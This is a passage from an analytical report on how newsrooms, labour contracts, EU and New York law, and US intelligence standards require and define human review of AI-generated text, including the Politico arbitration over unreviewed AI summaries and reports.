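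Editors at Fjell-Ljom, a local paper in the Norwegian town of Røros, reached a similar view after trying AI on hundreds of stories. Iver Waldahl Lillegjære and Liv Maren Mæhre Vold (2026), in *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen*, argue that a good model is not enough and that the newsroom has to control the workflow around it.

### Two Norwegian workflows

*I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes such workflows in unusual detail. Christoph Trattner, a professor of information science at the University of Bergen, asked three news organisations how much their human checks cost. He has an interest in all three. Schibsted Media, which owns the newspapers VG and Bergens Tidende, helps fund his research centre, as does Bergens Tidende, and he is preparing a funding application with Fjell-Ljom. His information also comes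 from the organisations' own staff.

VG, Norway's largest newspaper, publishes roughly 200 new articles a day. For each one, an AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details. A second model checks the suggestions before any journalist sees them. Across all the newsrooms using the system, the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts in October 2026. A journalist checks the remaining suggestions, and in some newsrooms an editor checks them too.

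If the same rate applied at VG, and the first model made one attempt per article, the second model would reject about 33 sets of suggestions a day. It makes sense to put this check first, because running a model again is easy and journalists' attention is limited. But the rejection rate alone isn't enough to judge the second model. Some of the 33 may have been fine, and some of the other 167 may contain errors that both models missed. For example, both might accept a headline saying that a court had "cleared" a politician when it had only dismissed the case on a technicality. Journalists might also look less carefully at suggestions if they know software has already checked them.

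Bergens Tidende, a regional daily, uses AI more narrowly, to write short versions of finished stories. The reporter who wrote the story must check the short version, and then an editor checks it. AI is not currently allowed to write the 15 to 20 stories of their own that the paper's reporters publish each day. Trattner got most of his figures for this from Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor.

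| What Trattner reports | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts rejected by the second model | About one in six | Reported for October 2026, all newsrooms using the system |
| Reporter's check at Bergens Tidende | A few seconds to a couple of minutes | Jan Stian Vold's estimate |
| Editor's check at Bergens Tidende | A minute or two | Jan Stian Vold's estimate |
| Writing the short version by hand | Three to five minutes | Jan Stian Vold's estimate |
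| Short versions that need a fix | About one in ten | Jan Stian Vold's guess |

On these estimates, the reporter saves between one and nearly five minutes per story. For the whole newsroom, this is a modest saving of between 15 minutes and a little over an hour and a half a day, before subtracting any time spent on fixes.

At the top of the estimated ranges, the two checks together take four minutes, which is as long as it often takes to write a short version by hand. The editor's minute or two reduces the time saved by using AI only if the editor would not have read a handwritten version anyway.

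At one in ten, about two short versions a day would need fixing. The usual faults are clumsy grammar and missing the point the reporter considers most important. Jan Stian Vold wrote that there were "almost never hallucinations", or statements the AI made up, and as far as the newspaper knows, it has never published a critical mistake this way. These answers are encouraging, but they cover only the errors that somebody noticed. Trattner reports no review of published short versions to count the errors that were missed.

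Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted Media, told Trattner that hallucinations were "surprisingly common". She was talking about AI content in general, whereas Jan Stian Vold was talking about summaries of finished articles. Trattner suggests that their accounts may differ because a narrow task produces fewer errors, or because a checker who knows the material finds the remaining ones faster. He says he cannot separate the two effects.

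### Checking a story that someone else reported

Trattner says the check at Bergens Tidende is quick because the story's reporter does it. The reporter already knows what the story says, which facts were hard to establish and which detail matters most. If the summary says the council "approved" a bridge when it only agreed to study one, the reporter will see the mistake without looking anything up.

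A reviewer who has never seen the story must first read it, then compare it with the short version. At 240 words a minute, the reading alone takes nearly four minutes for a 900-word article, about as long as the reporter would need to write the short version by hand. The editor at Bergens Tidende can finish in a minute or two, which suggests that they either already know the article from editing it or read the short version without rereading the whole article.

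Trattner contrasts the newsroom with surveys of office workers. In a survey of 3,200 employees by the software company Workday, rework used up nearly 40% of the time AI saved. In another, by BetterUp and Stanford researchers, 1,150 American employees reported spending nearly two hours dealing with each piece of "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but isn't. He acknowledges that these are self-reports about longer documents. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from the reviewer's knowledge. A better test would compare how long the reporter and a colleague from another desk take to check the same short versions, and which errors each finds.

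I would still expect the reporter to win such a test on speed, though not necessarily on every kind of error.

The reporter knows what they meant, so they may not notice that a short version would confuse anyone else. If they misunderstood a source, the AI will repeat the misunderstanding and the reporter will approve it again. An editor reading the text for the first time is more likely to catch both problems, which is a good reason to keep the second check.

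Other newsrooms use AI to draft whole articles, which makes the choice of reviewer even more important. At the Cleveland Plain Dealer, some reporters send notes to an AI writing tool, which drafts the article. The Spokesman-Review's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human* quotes the notice below these pieces, which states that Cleveland.com staff reviewed them but doesn't identify the reviewer. A reporter who attended an ice carving festival, for example, will recognise an invented detail in the article about it, while a colleague would need to check the notes and perhaps make a phone call. The paper's editor, Chris Quinn, says that relieving reporters of writing has freed up a working day a week for each of them, so a thorough review has to take less time than that to be worthwhile.

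Mediahuis, a Belgian publisher with about 25 titles, has tried a process that needs no reporter. Tobitt, in *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out ‘first-line’ news reporting*, describes the plan the company presented in February 2026. AI agents, programs that each do one part of the job, choose stories from a database of sources such as parliaments, news agencies, companies and politicians' posts. Others write the text, find pictures, and check for legal problems and factual errors. A person then reviews the story and publishes it.

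As at VG, software checks first and a person last, but the reviewer at Mediahuis has no reporting of their own to draw on. Opening the sources for a story with ten factual claims might take ten minutes, at a minute per claim, and the reviewer still would not know what the agents had left out. Checking only the claims flagged by the fact-checking agent would be faster, but the reviewer would miss any errors it failed to flag. Mediahuis reported "very encouraging results", but Tobitt's account gives no error rate.

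The work of checking an AI-written story also depends on its subject. Business Insider ran a month-long pilot of AI-written stories under human editors, and TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI* lists lottery jackpots and obituaries of chief executives among the subjects. An editor can check a jackpot against the lottery's website in seconds, but an obituary may include forty years of jobs, marriages and lawsuits, and an editor who never covered the person has to look up each one.

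### Alerts, chatbots and translations

The rule that a person must check everything before publication is hardest to apply when editors have no time to check the outputs, have too many to check, or cannot understand them.

Financial alerts are the obvious case where there is too little time for human review. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi do not make clear whether the Reuters verification rule covers the agency's six-to-eight-second alerts. A tool might show a journalist a figure beside its source sentence, and the journalist might press a button to publish it. Alternatively, conventional software might publish figures from structured data automatically, and the verification rule might apply only to text from generative models. Only the first arrangement would have a human in the loop. Under the second, editors would have to test the software on old announcements before switching it on.

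An alert could mislead even if a journalist approves it before publication. For example, a company might announce a net profit of €412 million and, further down, an adjusted profit of €438 million. The journalist can see that the alert's figure of €412 million matches the announcement, but probably can't work out whether analysts' forecasts referred to the adjusted figure. If they did, an alert that profits "missed forecasts" could be wrong. The journalist certainly can't establish whether the company's accounts are honest. An agency could publish the profit figure alone at once and hold back any comparison until a journalist has read the announcement.

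Chatbots for readers produce too many different answers for editors to approve each one. Poynter, an American journalism institute, makes an explicit exception for them in its *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy*, which newsrooms can adapt. Newsrooms that adopt it promise to "strive to verify" the generative AI content that readers see. Where they publish content such as chatbot responses without prior human review, the tools must have clear safeguards and use verified material, and the editorial team must monitor them regularly. The template also provides for testing tools for fairness and accuracy and for a way to turn them off.

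Under these rules, nobody is in the loop to check each answer before a reader sees it. Editors are on the loop for the chatbot as a whole and can switch it off after a bad answer, but by then a reader has already seen that answer.

Factchequeado, which checks facts for Spanish speakers in the United States, has safeguards for its chatbot, Chat Migrante. The chatbot draws on selected official sources and the organisation's own journalism. The supplier tests it automatically at regular intervals, and Factchequeado's staff evaluate it every fortnight. These details come from the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* (2026), for which Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics from 13 countries.

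Limiting the sources should reduce made-up answers, but a model can still combine two correct passages into a wrong one. Answers can also become outdated. If an application deadline changed the day after an evaluation, the chatbot could give the old date for nearly two weeks unless the automated tests or an update to its sources caught the error. A newsroom that wanted to keep prior review could have editors approve answers to the fifty most common questions and let the chatbot choose among them, but the chatbot would then be unable to answer any other questions.

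A newsroom may have plenty of time to check a translation but nobody able to do it. An editor who reads no Polish might still catch some errors by comparing the names, dates and figures in a Polish translation with the English original. But they can't tell whether a careful allegation has become a flat statement of fact.

Translating the text back into English with another tool can leave errors hidden. CNTI mentions translation tools that assume doctors are men and nurses are women, which people without the relevant expertise may not notice. In Polish, "the doctor said" needs a masculine or feminine verb. A tool could use the masculine verb for a female doctor, but the translation back into English would still read "the doctor said", so the English-speaking editor would not see the error. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, told Sharma that some such biases only become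 visible across thousands of texts.

AP requires people who work in Spanish to check its Spanish translations, so editors don't have to approve text they can't read. A small newsroom could pay an outside reader to check translations or publish only in languages its staff know. If it publishes in other languages anyway, labeling the translations as unchecked would be more honest than having an editor approve them.

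### How much one person can review

Almost all the newsrooms in Sharma's interviews still regard human oversight as the main safeguard for AI-generated content, but several interviewees worried about the people who have to provide it. Sannuta Raghu, head of AI product at the Indian news site Scroll, said staff now go over AI-assisted copy "with this fine-tooth comb", including copy they would otherwise have been comfortable publishing. The checking was causing fatigue, and Scroll has limited how much AI-assisted output it expects staff to review.

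Sharma does not say what the limit is or give evidence on whether Scroll's staff now catch more errors, but the reasoning for a limit is sound. Without one, a newsroom can handle extra output by spending less time on each check, and nobody outside can see the difference. If an editor may review only 30 summaries and the AI produces 60, the other 30 remain unpublished or go to somebody else, so managers can see that they are short of reviewers.

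A limit also reduces what a newsroom gains from AI. Chris Moran of *The Guardian* told Press Gazette much the same thing as Simon about rechecking, before *The Guardian* relaxed its rules. Sharma cites a survey of 448 newsrooms by FT Strategies and the publishers' association WAN-IFRA. Efficiency was the most common measure of success with AI, and 42% reported time saved. By that measure, a careful review looks like a loss even when it prevents an error.

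How a newsroom divides the work also matters. At Bergens Tidende, reporters check their own short versions, so most have only one or two to read. The editors still face up to 20 a day, which would take 20 to 40 minutes by Jan Stian Vold's estimates. Annika Ruoranen, formerly responsible for AI at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, told Sharma that middle managers were already "super packed" with daily work when she had to ask them to take on AI governance as well. Giving every final check to the same editors could therefore wear them out.

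Tired reviewers are likely to skip opening the sources, the slowest part of the job. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who is responsible for AI at Czech Television, told Sharma that it was "very easy not to open the citation snippets" and to end up with an almost finished article. She doubts that the EU's exemption of human-reviewed text from AI labelling will work well in practice.

Raghu is developing the "News Atom" to make checking quicker. It attaches information about origin, attribution and editorial context to each sentence of a story, so an editor could go straight from a doubtful sentence to the interview or document behind it, though they would still need time to read it. The IPTC, the news industry's standards body, is exploring whether the News Atom could become a common standard.

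## Human review as a condition in news contracts and law

A publisher that writes its own AI policy can usually change or ignore it without answering to anyone outside the company. Human review becomes enforceable only when someone else can complain that it did not happen and an outsider can decide the complaint. Some American journalists have achieved this through union contracts, under which an arbitrator's decision binds both sides. European Union law lets publishers leave AI-written text unlabelled if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. New York's legislature passed a labelling law for news in June 2026, but it seems to have dropped a human review requirement from the bill before passing it.

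An arbitrator or regulator may also have to decide what counts as review, which most newsroom policies leave open.

### What Politico promised its journalists

Politico, an American political news company owned by the German publisher Axel Springer, reached its first contract with its newsroom union in 2024. The union, the PEN Guild, represents journalists at Politico and at its energy and environment title, E&E News. It is part of the NewsGuild, which represents about 27,000 journalists across the United States.

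The agreement between Politico and the Washington-Baltimore News Guild (2024), the PEN Guild's regional parent, runs from February 2024 to the end of January 2027. Politico keeps "sole discretion" over editorial judgement and may introduce new technology, as long as it follows the contract's article on AI. That article has four main parts:

- **Notice.** Politico must tell the union at least 60 days before it introduces AI that will "materially and substantively impact" the journalists' duties. If the union asks, the company must bargain over the effects. If they reach no agreement, Politico may go ahead with its final proposal.
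- **Ethics and oversight.** When Politico or its employees use AI to "supplement or assist in their newsgathering", they must follow the company's standards of journalistic ethics and "involve human oversight".
- **Permission.** A supervisor or the executive editor must approve any use of new AI for the journalists' work.
- **Jobs.** Politico could not lay off established staff because of AI during the first 15 months. Anyone it lays off for that reason later gets ten extra weeks of severance pay.

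The notice clause gives the union time and information but no veto, since Politico can switch the tool on after the 60 days. The oversight clause has no time limit, so it is potentially the stronger protection. However, the AI article does not define "human oversight", and its examples of newsgathering are the "collection, organization, recording or maintenance of information". That description clearly covers a transcription tool but fits a tool that writes text for readers less well.

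The contract also bars strikes and slowdowns while it is in force. If Politico violated the contract's AI article, the journalists could file a grievance and, if that failed, go to arbitration.

### Two tools without an editor

The union took Politico to arbitration over two products. The first, Live Summaries, put AI-generated coverage of the Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate on Politico's homepage in 2024. The union alleged in NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025) that one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's stylebook bars, and misattributed political actions. It also alleged that Politico removed the errors quietly instead of following its normal correction procedure.

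Accounts differ slightly on whether editors had any control. MediaPost's *AI Fail Politico Tool Generates Factual Errors*, drawing on Nieman Lab's reporting, describes LETO, apparently the tool behind the summaries, as subject to editorial control but updating so quickly that editors could barely keep up. That would put the editors on the loop at best. If a summary changes every 30 seconds and a proper check takes a minute, an editor who never pauses can check only half the versions readers see.

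The second product, the Capitol AI Report-Builder, went live in March 2025 for subscribers to Politico Pro, the company's premium service. It used Politico's journalism to generate reports in response to subscribers' questions. *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* (Tani, 2025) reports that a staff member asked the tool what two nonexistent groups, the "Basket Weavers Guild" and the "League of Left-Handed Plumbers", were lobbying Congress about. The tool's output described the basket weavers as worried about data privacy and the plumbers as focusing on a bill about taxing tips.

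The question about left-handed plumbers was meant to trick the tool, but a lobbyist could easily ask about a real group that has taken no position on a bill and get an equally plausible answer. Another report referred to the "potential overturning" of Roe v. Wade, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court had overturned in 2022. Politico itself had broken the news that this was coming, and its product team later corrected the report's error. The union picked these examples, so they show the kinds of mistake the tool made but not how often it made them.

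Politico told Semafor, which published Tani's report, that subscribers were "thrilled" with the early results and that the tool was a work in progress. Politico's leaders had earlier compared the tool to a search engine for the company's existing reporting. Roush (2025), summarising Nieman Lab's report on the arbitration hearing transcript in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*, writes that deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz conceded he would not publish some of the tool's output as articles because it did "not reflect reality". Schatz argued that the newsroom's standards did not apply because the tool was "outside the newsroom", since product and engineering teams had built it and editorial staff did not review its output.

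This argument is partly circular. The union complained that nobody reviewed the reports, and Schatz cited that lack of review as a reason the review rule did not apply. A better argument, based on the contract's wording, was that writing reports for subscribers is not "newsgathering". However, the tool collected and organised information from Politico's journalism, which is close to the contract's own examples.

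### What the arbitrator decided

The arbitrator ruled against Politico on 26 November 2025. The union, NewsGuild, describes his findings in *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). He found that Politico had posted the Live Summaries prominently on its homepage, outside its normal content system and without human editing, and had not corrected their factual errors or added missing context. He also found that the Report-Builder had produced 500-word reports, with headlines and citations to journalists' bylined work, without editorial review, and that Politico had failed to give the union notice or a chance to bargain over either product.

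The union quotes the arbitrator as writing that AI, "as used in these instances, cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". The words "as used in these instances" matter because he was judging two products from 2024 and 2025 that nobody edited. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) prints in full a joint statement to staff from Politico's chief executive and its global editor-in-chief. They wrote that they respected the decision and would follow through on their commitments, and that Politico did "not plan on being left behind". They did not discuss the individual findings.

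If the union's account is right, the arbitrator rejected the idea that a publisher can escape an oversight clause by having engineers build the product, which matters because many AI products come from outside the newsroom. The ruling probably gives much less guidance on how thorough the oversight has to be. Nobody had edited the summaries or reviewed the reports, so the arbitrator could find a violation without setting a minimum. The union would have had a harder case if an editor had spent ten seconds on each summary. The union calls the decision a precedent, but other arbitrators do not have to follow it, though they may find it persuasive.

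The union and the company then spent months negotiating a remedy. In May 2026, Politico agreed to close the Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The shutdown was a settlement reached after the ruling, and the union's announcement does not suggest that the arbitrator ordered it.

The same announcement dates the first grievances to August 2024 and says they covered both products. That can't be quite right, because the Report-Builder did not go live until the following March, and Tani reported that the union complained about it in 2025. Either way, the process was slow. The ruling came 15 months after the convention, and the Report-Builder seems to have stayed available for about six months after that. A contract can stop a publisher from using a tool without review, but many subscribers may have read its reports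 by then.

### Clauses that name the reviewer

Other unions have negotiated more precise wording. The Communications Workers of America (CWA), the NewsGuild's parent union, reprints one such clause in *Ziff Davis Creators Guild (ZDCG) 2024 Contract Negotiations on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under the contract, Ziff Davis, which publishes PCMag, Mashable and Lifehacker, may create or publish content made with generative AI only at the direction of "human beings with editing responsibilities" and with their editorial review.

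This clause settles two questions that Politico's AI article leaves open. The reviewer must be someone whose job includes editing, so an engineer who glances at the output would not qualify. The review must also happen before publication, so having an editor watch a live feed and remove mistakes would not be enough. The clause applies to content that AI creates, which avoids a dispute over what newsgathering means. Taken literally, it would also rule out a chatbot that writes fresh answers for readers.

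Ziff Davis must also label AI content conspicuously if it appears in a publication that carries union members' bylines, even when an editor has reviewed it. The definition of generative AI excludes spell-checkers and grammar checkers. The clause doesn't require the editor to open any sources, and it sets no minimum time for the review.

The union had to fight for this wording, according to its own case study. Ziff Davis's negotiators first said they had no plans for new AI tools. Then a news report revealed that a company behind AI articles with fake bylines at other publications had once listed Ziff Davis as a client. In July 2024, 92% of the union's members at Ziff Davis pledged to strike on Amazon Prime Day, an important day for the company's revenue, and the company agreed to the AI protections. The members' highest priority on AI was job security, and the contract also forbids layoffs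 and base salary cuts due to generative AI. Review clauses therefore protect jobs as well as readers, and a union may care more about having an editor involved than about how many errors the editor finds.

Byline clauses can also give reporters some power to insist on a proper check of AI-generated text, because they let reporters withhold their names. Politico, for example, cannot print a journalist's byline over their protest. Without that right, reporters may have to answer to readers for text they did not write. Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* reports that McClatchy, an American newspaper chain, planned to put reporters' names on AI-generated content wherever a union contract did not prohibit it.

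NewsGuild president Jon Schleuss says in Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) that the union had between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions by July 2026. Most journalists still have no such contract. Columbia Journalism Review's *In a Volatile Landscape for AI and Labor Rights* cites a 2022 Pew Research Center survey in which only about one in six journalists at American news outlets belonged to a union.

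### The European choice between review and a label

A law can cover publishers that have no union. The rule on text in Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers anyone who uses an AI system professionally.

A publisher must disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if it publishes the text to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The rule normally wouldn't cover an article that a reporter wrote from an AI transcript, because a person wrote the published words. A council's budget is a matter of public interest and a horoscope presumably isn't, but a football result could be argued either way.

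The publisher need not disclose this if the text has been through "a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Both conditions are necessary. (There is also an exception for uses that the law authorises in order to fight crime.)

| AI-written text | Review or editorial control? | Editorial responsibility? | Label required? |
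|---|---|---|---|
| Budget story that a newspaper editor compares with the council's documents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Election alert that a newspaper sends automatically | Not of this alert | Yes | Probably |
| Budget story that a volunteer checks for an anonymous website | Yes | No | Yes |
| Horoscope | No | Yes | Probably not, as it is hardly a matter of public interest |

The election alert is the hardest of these cases. The exception seems not to cover it, because the content itself must have been through the required process and the editors tested only the tool. But the newspaper could argue that its editors exercised "editorial control" when they tested the software and decided what it may publish, and the word "or" in the exception does suggest that editorial control can be something other than a person reading the text.

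The law therefore doesn't oblige anyone to review AI text, since a publisher can always add a label instead. However, the Reuters Institute's surveys show that readers are much less comfortable with AI-made news, so many publishers will want to avoid the label. This gives them a reason to review the text, but also to spend as little as possible on the review.

The exception covers only text. If the budget story includes a deepfake (an AI-made image, recording or video that could pass for real), an editor's approval does not remove the duty to disclose it.

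*European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) sets out the commitments in a voluntary code that independent experts drew up and the Commission published on 10 June 2026. In Commitment 4, on published text, signatories promise to have appropriate policies for human review or editorial control "prior to publication", so they cannot rely on an editor who checks the text after it has gone live. They also promise that a person or organisation will hold editorial responsibility.

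Signatories that count as media service providers under the European Media Freedom Act can use the exception more easily, by applying their existing review procedures and professional standards "as appropriate". Media service providers are, roughly, people and organisations that professionally provide news or other media and have editorial responsibility for the content. A newspaper that already has an editor read every story may not need a new procedure for AI text, but a charity that publishes AI-written reports on housing policy probably would.

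When work on the code began, the Commission also planned guidelines to explain the scope of Article 50. Such guidelines can help publishers interpret the article, but only the EU's courts can give a binding interpretation.

### An editor who does not open the sources

Suppose an AI system writes a 400-word story about a council budget, with ten factual claims and a link to the source for each. An editor reads it in 90 seconds, fixes a comma and presses "approve" without opening any of the links. The story says the council will cut its library budget by 12%, but the figure in the source is 2%.

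On a literal reading of the exception, the newspaper doesn't need to label this story, because a person reviewed the text before publication and the newspaper holds editorial responsibility. The exception sets no requirements for sources, accuracy or the length of a review. But the editor could not have discovered the mistake, so the review was nominal, at least for the facts.

The argument for a stricter reading is that the exception makes sense only if review gives readers some protection in place of the label. The editor's 90-second review protected readers from bad grammar and perhaps from an obviously absurd claim, but not from a believable wrong number. A regulator could reasonably conclude that a "process of human review" has to be capable of finding errors, and I think this is the better reading. A publisher could reply that editors have always approved human reporters' stories without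 checking every source. But when a reporter wrote the story, at least one person had read the documents, and in this case nobody has.

Under the easier route for media organisations, a newspaper's position depends on its own rules. If the rules require an editor to compare every figure with its source, an editor who reviews an article without doing so has broken them, and the newspaper can hardly claim to have applied its existing procedures. If the rules require only that "an editor reviews all AI content", the same editor has followed them. A newspaper with the vaguer rule is therefore safer. The phrase "as appropriate" gives a regulator only a weak basis for objecting.

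There is still a good reason to defer to newspapers' own standards. If officials decided whether an editor had checked a story about the government carefully enough, they would be supervising the press. But deferring also means that a careless newsroom can meet the review requirement.

Editorial responsibility partly makes up for inadequate review. If a story falsely accuses a contractor of fraud, the contractor can sue the publisher whether or not the editor opened the links, but a mistake about the library budget is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

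It is also hard to prove whether someone properly reviewed a story. The publishing system may record who approved it and when, but not what they looked at. A regulator that sees 40 approvals in ten minutes could infer that nobody checked the sources, but a single approval after 90 seconds shows very little. The AI Act allows fines for breaches of Article 50 of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies), but even large fines will not deter nominal review if regulators can't detect it.

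### New York's FAIR News Act

New York's bill on AI in news changed considerably before it passed. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025) lists the sections of each version. The original, from August 2025, had sections on telling news workers and consumers about AI, overseeing AI systems and protecting jobs. In February 2026, PYMNTS's *NY Bill Would Require Disclosure of AI-Generated Material in News Stories* (2026) reported that the bill would also require human review before publication. The final version has sections only on legislative intent, definitions, transparency requirements and enforcement.

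The legislature passed that version in early June 2026 as S.8451-B/A.8962-B. News organisations operating in the state would have to put clear disclaimers on published content generated wholly or substantially by AI, according to Writers Guild of America East's *New York Legislature Passes Landmark Bill to Disclose AI-Generated News* (2026). The bill no longer includes the section on oversight, and it seems to have also dropped the requirement that a person review the content. If so, a publisher could comply by labelling AI stories that nobody has read.

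TheWrap's *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content* reports that the act also keeps journalists' confidential material away from AI systems. The article may describe an earlier version of the bill. The original amended the state's civil rights law, which protects reporters' sources, but the final version amends only the state's business law.

Human work still matters indirectly because of an exemption discussed in the Senate debate. The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act Heads to Hochul for Signature* (2026) reports that Patricia Fahy, the bill's Senate sponsor, told colleagues that the act would cover neither articles eligible for copyright protection nor help from tools like spell-checkers. American copyright law protects only what a human author has created, so the copyright exemption depends on how much of the writing a person did.

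New York's exemption rewards rewriting, which makes sense for a law about who wrote the news but does nothing to encourage checking. Two editors might receive the same AI-written budget story. The first spends half an hour comparing it with the council's documents, finds no mistakes and changes nothing. The text has no human author, so it is probably not eligible for copyright and needs a disclaimer. The second never opens the documents but rewrites most of the sentences in a livelier style. That version may well be eligible for copyright, and so exempt, even if every figure in it is wrong. In Europe, the first editor's story would clearly qualify for the exception.

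Senators also argued over the words "substantially composed" and who would decide whether a story met that standard. It isn't obvious, for example, whether a story meets it if AI drafts 600 words and a reporter rewrites 250 of them.

### The arguments over the New York bill

The unions argue that readers should know when AI has written their news, and that disclosure protects readers' trust and the value of original reporting. The NewsGuild, the Writers Guild of America East and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill. Susan DeCarava, president of the NewsGuild of New York, called it a "first legislative step" towards holding media companies accountable for how they use AI. The bill now does less than the original version, because its section on workplace protections has also been removed.

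The New York State Broadcasters Association objects that the bill bases liability on whether AI was used instead of on whether the story is true, so a station could break the law with an accurate report. That is correct, but a disclosure law is meant to tell readers how a story was made, and an accurate story can still mislead them about that. The association's objection about material from elsewhere is harder to answer, because a local station could be liable for a national or international report without knowing that its supplier had used AI. Limiting liability to publishers that knew, or should have known, about the AI use would solve most of this problem.

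The broadcasters' most serious objection is that the state's attorney general would gain the authority to examine newsrooms to see whether stories needed a disclaimer, which they argue raises First Amendment questions. To prove that AI wrote most of a story, investigators might want drafts, notes and software records, some of which could identify confidential sources. During the Senate debate, opponents also worried about politically motivated cases. Senator George Borrello thought the bill was well intentioned in some ways but could "quickly go off the rails", and he voted against it.

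It is unclear whether Governor Kathy Hochul has signed or vetoed the FAIR News Act. A BillTrack50 record from 2 September 2026 lists the act's return to the Senate on 5 June as the last action. In November 2026 Hochul vetoed a different bill, which would have made AI platforms warn users that their output may be inaccurate. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reports that she found it too broad, partly because it would have covered artistic content, and thought it might conflict with free-speech protections. The legislature had passed that bill almost unanimously, so broad support in Albany would not guarantee that she signs the FAIR News Act. The act is narrower because it covers only news, but a government rule about what news organisations must print also raises free-speech questions.

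### Who can find out that nobody checked

| | Politico's contract | Article 50(4) | FAIR News Act, as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI that assists newsgathering (oversight), or that materially changes journalists' duties (notice) | Publishing AI text to inform the public on a matter of public interest | Publishing news that AI has wholly or substantially generated |
| Reviewer | A human, not further defined in the AI article | Anyone who carries out the review or editorial control, plus a person or organisation with editorial responsibility | Apparently none |
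| Proof | Testimony and documents at an arbitration hearing | The publisher's procedures and records | Evidence of how much of the text AI composed |
| Sanction | An arbitrator's ruling, after which the parties negotiated a shutdown | A fine | Legal action by the attorney general |

The contract has the weakest formal sanction, but it is the only one of the three known to have ended with a publisher withdrawing AI products. This is partly because the people enforcing it worked for the publisher. Politico's journalists could see that the summaries had bypassed the normal publishing system, and could type questions into the Report-Builder themselves. A European regulator looking at an unlabelled story cannot tell from the page whether AI wrote it or whether an editor opened the sources.

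Politico's contract may also cover products that Article 50(4) does not. An AI-written report for one paying subscriber is arguably not published to inform the public, so a European publisher might not have to label it under the article's rule on text. According to the union, the arbitrator found that Politico's contract required human oversight of the same kind of report. But the contract expires on 31 January 2027, and Politico can try to negotiate different wording for the next one.

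## Human verification in intelligence analysis and open-source investigation

Outsiders rarely see intelligence reports, so the main safeguard is the agency's own rules on how analysts must justify a conclusion. The US rules predate generative AI, but they are far more specific about what a person has to do than most newsroom AI policies.

### From an output to a judgement

Software can mark an object in a satellite image as a missile launcher and give it a score of 0.95. The analyst still has to supply the judgement a commander needs, such as "a missile unit has probably moved into the valley", with the evidence for it and some idea of how good that evidence is.

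Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets out what analysts at American intelligence agencies must do. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued it to cover all their analytic products. The table shows how its most relevant duties apply to the launcher.

| Duty under Directive 203 | What it means for the flagged launcher |
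|---|---|
| Describe the quality and credibility of sources | When did the satellite take the image? How often is the software wrong in this terrain? Could the enemy have parked a decoy there? |
| Use all available information | Do earlier images, intercepted messages or local reports support the flag or contradict it? |
| Separate information from assumptions and judgements | "The vehicle is 12 metres long" is information. "Fuel trucks never park there" is an assumption. "It is a launcher" is a judgement. |
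| Analyse alternatives | It might be a fuel truck, a crane or a decoy. |
| Express and explain uncertainty | How likely is it to be a launcher, and how good is the basis for thinking so? |

No separate standard requires corroboration by a second source, so an analyst may report something important from a single source. The analyst must still describe that source's weaknesses and acknowledge significant contrary evidence.

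The last duty covers both likelihood and confidence, which people often confuse. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen, and Directive 203 sets the terms for expressing it. "Very unlikely" means 5 to 20%, "roughly even chance" 45 to 55%, "likely" 55 to 80%, "very likely" 80 to 95% and "almost certain" 95 to 99%. Confidence depends on the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, but low confidence in a "likely" judgment that depends on one blurred image.

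Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. For example, they could write, "The vehicle is likely a missile launcher. We have low confidence in this assessment because it relies on one image and the enemy has used decoys nearby."

According to a research summary by the National Intelligence University, the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was among the estimates that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required US intelligence agencies to evaluate whether their products properly expressed uncertainty.

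The software's score of 0.95 is neither a likelihood nor a confidence level. It could serve as a likelihood if tests had shown that 95 out of 100 flags with that score were correct in similar terrain where launchers were about as common. Even then, it would give the commander no information about decoys or the age of the image.

*Sustaining Decision Advantage*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that the standards suit a world of scarce, secret information and long written reports, and that following them can become a bureaucratic performance. The criticism has some merit, since an analyst could paste the same paragraph about source quality into every report, which would make the review nominal. But agencies must already apply the standards in a way that suits each product's purpose and timeline, so a two-line warning does not need a page of alternatives.

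### Which American rules still apply

ODNI reapproved Directive 203 in June 2023, according to its page *IC Analytic Standards*. Directives 203 and 206 were both still on the official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, in April 2026. Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a numbered citation wherever a judgement or a confidence level depends on a source. Federal News Network reported that a later standard covers citations of open-source and commercial data, including AI-powered services.

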